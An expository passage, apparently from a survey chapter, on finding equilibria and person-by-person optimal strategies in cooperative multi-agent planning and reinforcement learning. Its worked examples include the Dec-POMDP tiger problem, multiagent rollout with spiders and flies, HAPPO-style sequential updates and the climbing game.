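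If two members must use the same randomized policy, finding an equilibrium can be hard even with the full payoff table. Ghosh and Hollender study two-player games in which swapping the players does not change their common payoff. The largest entry in the table immediately gives a deterministic equilibrium, but it usually requires the players to choose different actions. Finding an equilibrium in which both use the same policy is CLS-complete, whether the solution must be exact or may have a small error, if running time can grow only polynomially with the number of digits in that error. Gradient descent is fast when larger errors are allowed.

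Absentmindedness makes the search harder still, since the same policy can then apply several times in one run. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show that finding a stationary point of a written-out tree to high precision remains CLS-complete. Finding a strategy that cannot be improved by changing a single policy is PLS-complete, even with two actions per decision and at most two uses of a policy in one run. If the number of actions has no fixed limit, no fast algorithm can find even a coarse approximation to such a strategy unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. Improving one policy can then mean maximizing a polynomial in many variables, so even a single update may be hard.

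## One agent at a time in sequential planning and learning

A team of robots usually has to act many times to finish a task. Finding the best strategy for such a team is NEXP-hard, so planners often improve one agent's behavior at a time and accept a person-by-person optimal result. Researchers who train agents by trial and error use similar methods and have proved similar guarantees. The teams in this section maximize a reward, except under "Choosing moves in turn", where they minimize a cost.

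### Decentralized POMDPs

Planning researchers model such a team as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, and every agent chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine the team's shared reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation, which may be noisy, but never sees the state itself or the other agents' observations.

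An agent's policy is its complete set of rules, which gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have received. One planner can work out all the policies together beforehand, but the agents must then follow them without sharing what they observe.

In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003), Nair, Tambe and colleagues use an example with two agents and two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and treasure is behind the other. At each step, each agent opens a door or listens. If both listen, each independently hears which side the tiger is on and is right 85 percent of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure take new random positions.

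| Joint action | Team's reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Over three steps, an agent can face seven histories: the empty one at the first step, two at the second and four at the third. It therefore has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ deterministic policies, and the team has about 4.8 million joint strategies.

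### Alternating best replies

Nair and colleagues' method, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), starts from random policies and improves one agent's entire policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Because each update covers all of an agent's steps, the result is person-by-person optimal even though each agent makes many decisions.

For three steps, Nair and colleagues needed about 4 million evaluations to search all strategies and only 7,000 to run JESP.

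They also found a quicker way to compute each best reply. Once the other agent's policy is fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem. It must track where the tiger probably is and what the other agent has probably heard, because the other agent's next action depends on what it has heard. The planner can then find the best reply by working backward from the last step. For three steps, comparing every policy in each update took more than five minutes in total, while the backward method took too little time to register. For seven steps, where an agent has $3^{127}$ policies, the backward method took 30 seconds, about 22 times as long as it took for six steps.

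JESP can stop far below the best reward. Nair and colleagues tried a version in which both agents can open the right-hand door together without a penalty if the tiger is there. Always opening that door then yields an average of 10 per step, or 20 over two steps. JESP sometimes stopped at −4, which the agents get by listening twice. If one agent always listens, the other would do worse by opening a door. Even after hearing the tiger once, it would expect

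$$0.85 \times 9 - 0.15 \times 101 = -7.5,$$

compared with −2 for listening again. Random restarts found the strategy worth 20.

(With the original rewards, Nair and colleagues give −6 as the best result for three steps, which is what the agents get by always listening. This seems to be an error. If both listen twice, and each then opens a door only after hearing the tiger behind the other one both times, they get about 5.2.)

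When a task has no fixed end, the histories grow without limit. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives each agent a finite-state controller, a policy with a limited number of internal memory states. The method still searches for a Nash equilibrium.

### Choosing moves in turn

Even if every agent sees the full state, the number of joint actions can make planning impractical. Suppose ten spiders chase a fly on a grid, and each can move in four directions or stay still. They have $5^{10}$ joint moves, nearly 10 million, at every step.

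In *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, Dimitri Bertsekas describes a way to choose moves for ten spiders chasing flies with 50 evaluations per step, instead of one for each of the 5^10 joint moves. The method starts from a simple base policy, such as "move toward the nearest fly". The first spider evaluates each of its five moves, assuming that the others follow the base policy now and that everyone follows it afterward, and picks the move with the lowest expected cost. Each later spider does the same, taking the choices already made as fixed. The resulting policy's expected cost is never higher than the base policy's.

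Bertsekas illustrates the benefit with two spiders and two flies on a line. Suppose the flies stay at 0 and 10, the spiders start at 6 and 8, and the cost is the time needed to catch both flies. Under the base policy, both spiders go right. The second catches the fly at 10 after two steps, but the first is then at 8 and needs eight more steps to reach the other fly, for a total of ten. With rollout, the first spider takes into account that the second will catch the fly at 10, so it goes left at once. The spiders catch both flies in six steps, the best possible time.

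The spiders must all know the current state, choose in an agreed order and tell one another their choices. If they choose at the same time, each expecting the others to follow the base policy, the cost can rise. Bertsekas gives an example with two agents in which the cost is 0 if their choices differ, 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. If the base policy is for both to choose 0, each switches to 1 and the cost doubles.

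Rollout cannot improve a base policy that is already person-by-person optimal. Bertsekas expects this to be rare because base policies are usually simple rules of thumb. Using each improved policy as the next base gives agent-by-agent policy iteration. This ends at a person-by-person optimum if agents keep their current choices when tied. With $m$ agents, $s$ actions each and $n$ states, a round of improvement takes at most $smn$ evaluations, compared with $s^mn$ if the agents' actions are optimized jointly.

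We can also treat the spiders as a single decision maker who chooses their moves one after another and remembers the earlier choices. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, for which standard policy iteration finds the global optimum. However, this requires a value for every partial combination of moves, or about 2.4 million values for each arrangement of ten spiders and the fly. Agent-by-agent policy iteration avoids this work but does not guarantee a global optimum.

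### Learning in turn

In reinforcement learning, agents improve their policies through trial and error, without being given a model of their environment. If they all learn at once, each agent's update can undermine the others' updates.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two agents each pick a number and the reward is the product. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and can adjust the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. They limit the size of an update so that each mean can move by at most 1.

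If both agents update at the same time, the first raises its mean to 0.75 because the second's mean was positive, and the second lowers its mean to −0.75 because the first's was negative. The expected reward falls to −0.5625. If the first agent updates before the second, the second responds to a mean of 0.75 and raises its own to 1.25, which gives an expected reward of 0.9375.

Kuba and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this idea, called HATRPO and HAPPO, in which agents update in turn and limit each change. To see why updating in turn works, let $V(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ under the current policies. Let $Q_1(s,a_1)$ be its value if the first agent takes action $a_1$ and the second follows its current policy, and let $Q(s,a_1,a_2)$ be its value if they take $a_1$ and $a_2$. Then

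$$Q(s,a_1,a_2) - V(s) = \big[Q_1(s,a_1) - V(s)\big] + \big[Q(s,a_1,a_2) - Q_1(s,a_1)\big].$$

If the first agent chooses an action that makes the first bracket positive, and the second agent then chooses one that makes the second bracket positive, their joint action is an improvement.

New policies also change which states the team visits. Kuba and colleagues allow for this with a penalty on large changes. If $J$ is the team's expected total reward, $\pi$ the current strategy and $\pi'$ the new one, they prove that

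$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + \sum_i \big[L_i - C D_i\big].$$

$L_i$ is the average gain from agent $i$'s new policy, given the new policies of the agents that updated before it, in the states that the old strategy visits. $D_i$ measures how much agent $i$'s policy changes in the state where it changes most, and $C$ is a constant. Each agent chooses its new policy to maximize its own bracket. Keeping its old policy would make the bracket zero, so the maximum is never negative and the team's expected reward never falls.

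If the agents update in a random order and every order has some chance, every joint strategy that the process keeps coming arbitrarily close to is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could still gain would eventually go first and make the change. But the equilibrium need not be the best one. When agents value only the immediate reward, $C$ is zero and each update is an ordinary best reply, so the method can stop wherever policy-by-policy improvement can.

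The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, exact values for $L_i$, and agents that all see the full state. Kuba and colleagues also require every policy to give each action at least some small probability. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the two guarantees to a family of algorithms. They say they assume full observation because Dec-POMDPs are so hard to solve, though in their experiments agents often see only part of the state.

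HATRPO and HAPPO also approximate the method in the proofs. They represent policies with neural networks, estimate the gains from samples, and replace the penalty with a simpler limit on each update. In tests on simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, Kuba and colleagues found that both algorithms earned more reward than earlier ones. On three maps from the video game StarCraft II, all the methods they compared won every game. These tests only compare algorithms with one another, so they do not measure how close any of them came to the best joint strategy.

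More recently, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) has built on the same sequential scheme to train agents for fairness.

### Small steps taken together

Agents can also update at the same time if each changes its policy only slightly. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, study agents who all see the state but may have different rewards. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent alone switches policy, its expected reward changes by the same amount as the potential, a single function of the joint strategy. For a team with one shared reward, the potential is the team's expected total reward.

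If each agent moves its policy a small step in the direction that raises its own reward fastest, the joint strategy moves in the direction that raises the potential fastest. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the agents reach a strategy from which none could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone, after a number of updates at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the agents have to estimate the directions from samples, the bound is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 64. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for a different gradient method, given exact values and some technical conditions.

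These results all concern how quickly agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, not how good it is.

### The climbing game

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) devised a small game that researchers still use to test whether learning agents find the best equilibrium. Agent A chooses a row, agent B chooses a column, and both receive the payoff shown.

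| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random and then take turns making best replies. Against a random partner, A expects $-19/3$ from $a_0$, $-23/3$ from $a_1$ and $11/3$ from $a_2$.

| Update | New choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both choose at random | −3.44 |
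| A | $a_2$ | 3.67 |
| B | $b_1$ | 6 |
| A | $a_1$ | 7 |

B has no better reply to $a_1$ than $b_1$, so the search stops at 7, although 11 is available. If B goes first, the agents choose $b_2$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $a_1$ in turn, and the search again stops at 7.

The action needed for the best result is risky unless the partner cooperates. If B chooses $b_0$ with some probability and splits the rest evenly between the other two actions, A prefers $a_0$ only when that probability exceeds about 65 percent. A random partner chooses $b_0$ only a third of the time, so A picks the safe action $a_2$, which gives B a reason to avoid $b_0$ too. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem "relative overgeneralisation". *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same averages to show that agents who follow the gradient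 also shift at first toward $a_2$ and $b_2$.

Claus and Boutilier's agents had to estimate the payoffs by playing repeatedly. They first settled on $(a_2,b_2)$. B then learned that $b_1$ was better, and A eventually switched to $a_1$. From there, if A alone tried $a_0$ or B alone tried $b_0$, they incurred a penalty of 30.

Claus and Boutilier also compared agents that observed only their own actions and rewards with agents that saw each other's actions. In a simpler game, the better-informed agents learned only slightly faster. They had a value for every joint action, but still chose their own actions by averaging those values over what they expected their partner to do.

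### Getting past the equilibrium

One remedy is to make agents more optimistic about their partners. Claus and Boutilier tried valuing each action by its payoff if the partner responded in the best way. In the climbing game, $a_0$ is then worth 11, $a_1$ is worth 7 and $a_2$ is worth 6, so A would choose $a_0$, and B would choose $b_0$ for the same reason.

Optimism alone does not help when several joint actions are equally good. In another of their games, each of two pairs of actions gives a reward of 10, but combining an action from one pair with an action from the other gives −10. Purely optimistic agents did badly because they could not agree on a pair. Agents that also considered how likely their partner was to match them reached one of the best equilibria every time, but they had to see each other's actions to do this.

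Later researchers adapted optimism to neural networks. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses a version of the climbing game with 25 rounds, where the highest possible total is 275. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that total for its method and 150 to 175 for the others, which is 6 or 7 per round. The game was still in use in 2026, when *QSIM* (2026) included it as a test of whether agents can escape local optima. (*QSIM* lists the joint action worth 5 as one such optimum, but B can raise the payoff to 6 alone.)

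Another approach uses autoregressive policies, which let each agent see the actions earlier agents have just chosen. If B sees A's action, B can learn to answer $a_0$ with $b_0$, and A can then choose $a_0$ safely. When the agents alternate best replies from a random start, this works if B updates first. If A updates first, A settles on $a_2$, and B's unused replies to the other actions stay random. The team ends at 6, worse than the 7 it reaches when B cannot see A's action.

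*Backpropagation Through Agents* (2024) trains policies of this kind so that each agent's learning accounts for how its action affects later agents. In its tests, only this method reached the best equilibrium in both of Claus and Boutilier's games. Seeing earlier actions was not enough by itself, since a simpler autoregressive method fell short at first and found the best strategy only after the researchers represented the earlier actions by longer vectors.

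The common-information approach, which Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis set out in 2013, guarantees global optimality. It introduces an imaginary coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. At each step, the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, a rule that turns the agent's private information into an action. The agents can work out these prescriptions themselves, so they don't need a real coordinator. Since the coordinator is a single decision maker who forgets nothing, backward induction finds the best joint strategy.

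The coordinator chooses all the prescriptions together, so the search cannot get stuck when an improvement requires two agents to change at once. In the climbing game, the agents have no private information, so the coordinator picks the best of nine joint actions.

The amount of computation depends on how much private information the agents have. Suppose the agents in the tiger problem learn each other's observations one step late. Each then has only one private observation at a time, so a prescription assigns one of three actions to each of two sounds. There are nine prescriptions per agent and 81 joint prescriptions at each step, however long the task lasts. If the agents never share their observations, each has 64 possible histories by the seventh step and $3^{64}$ possible prescriptions, about $3 \times 10^{30}$. The coordinator also has to plan for many beliefs about the state and the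 agents' private information, so even the version with delayed sharing can be hard to solve over many steps.
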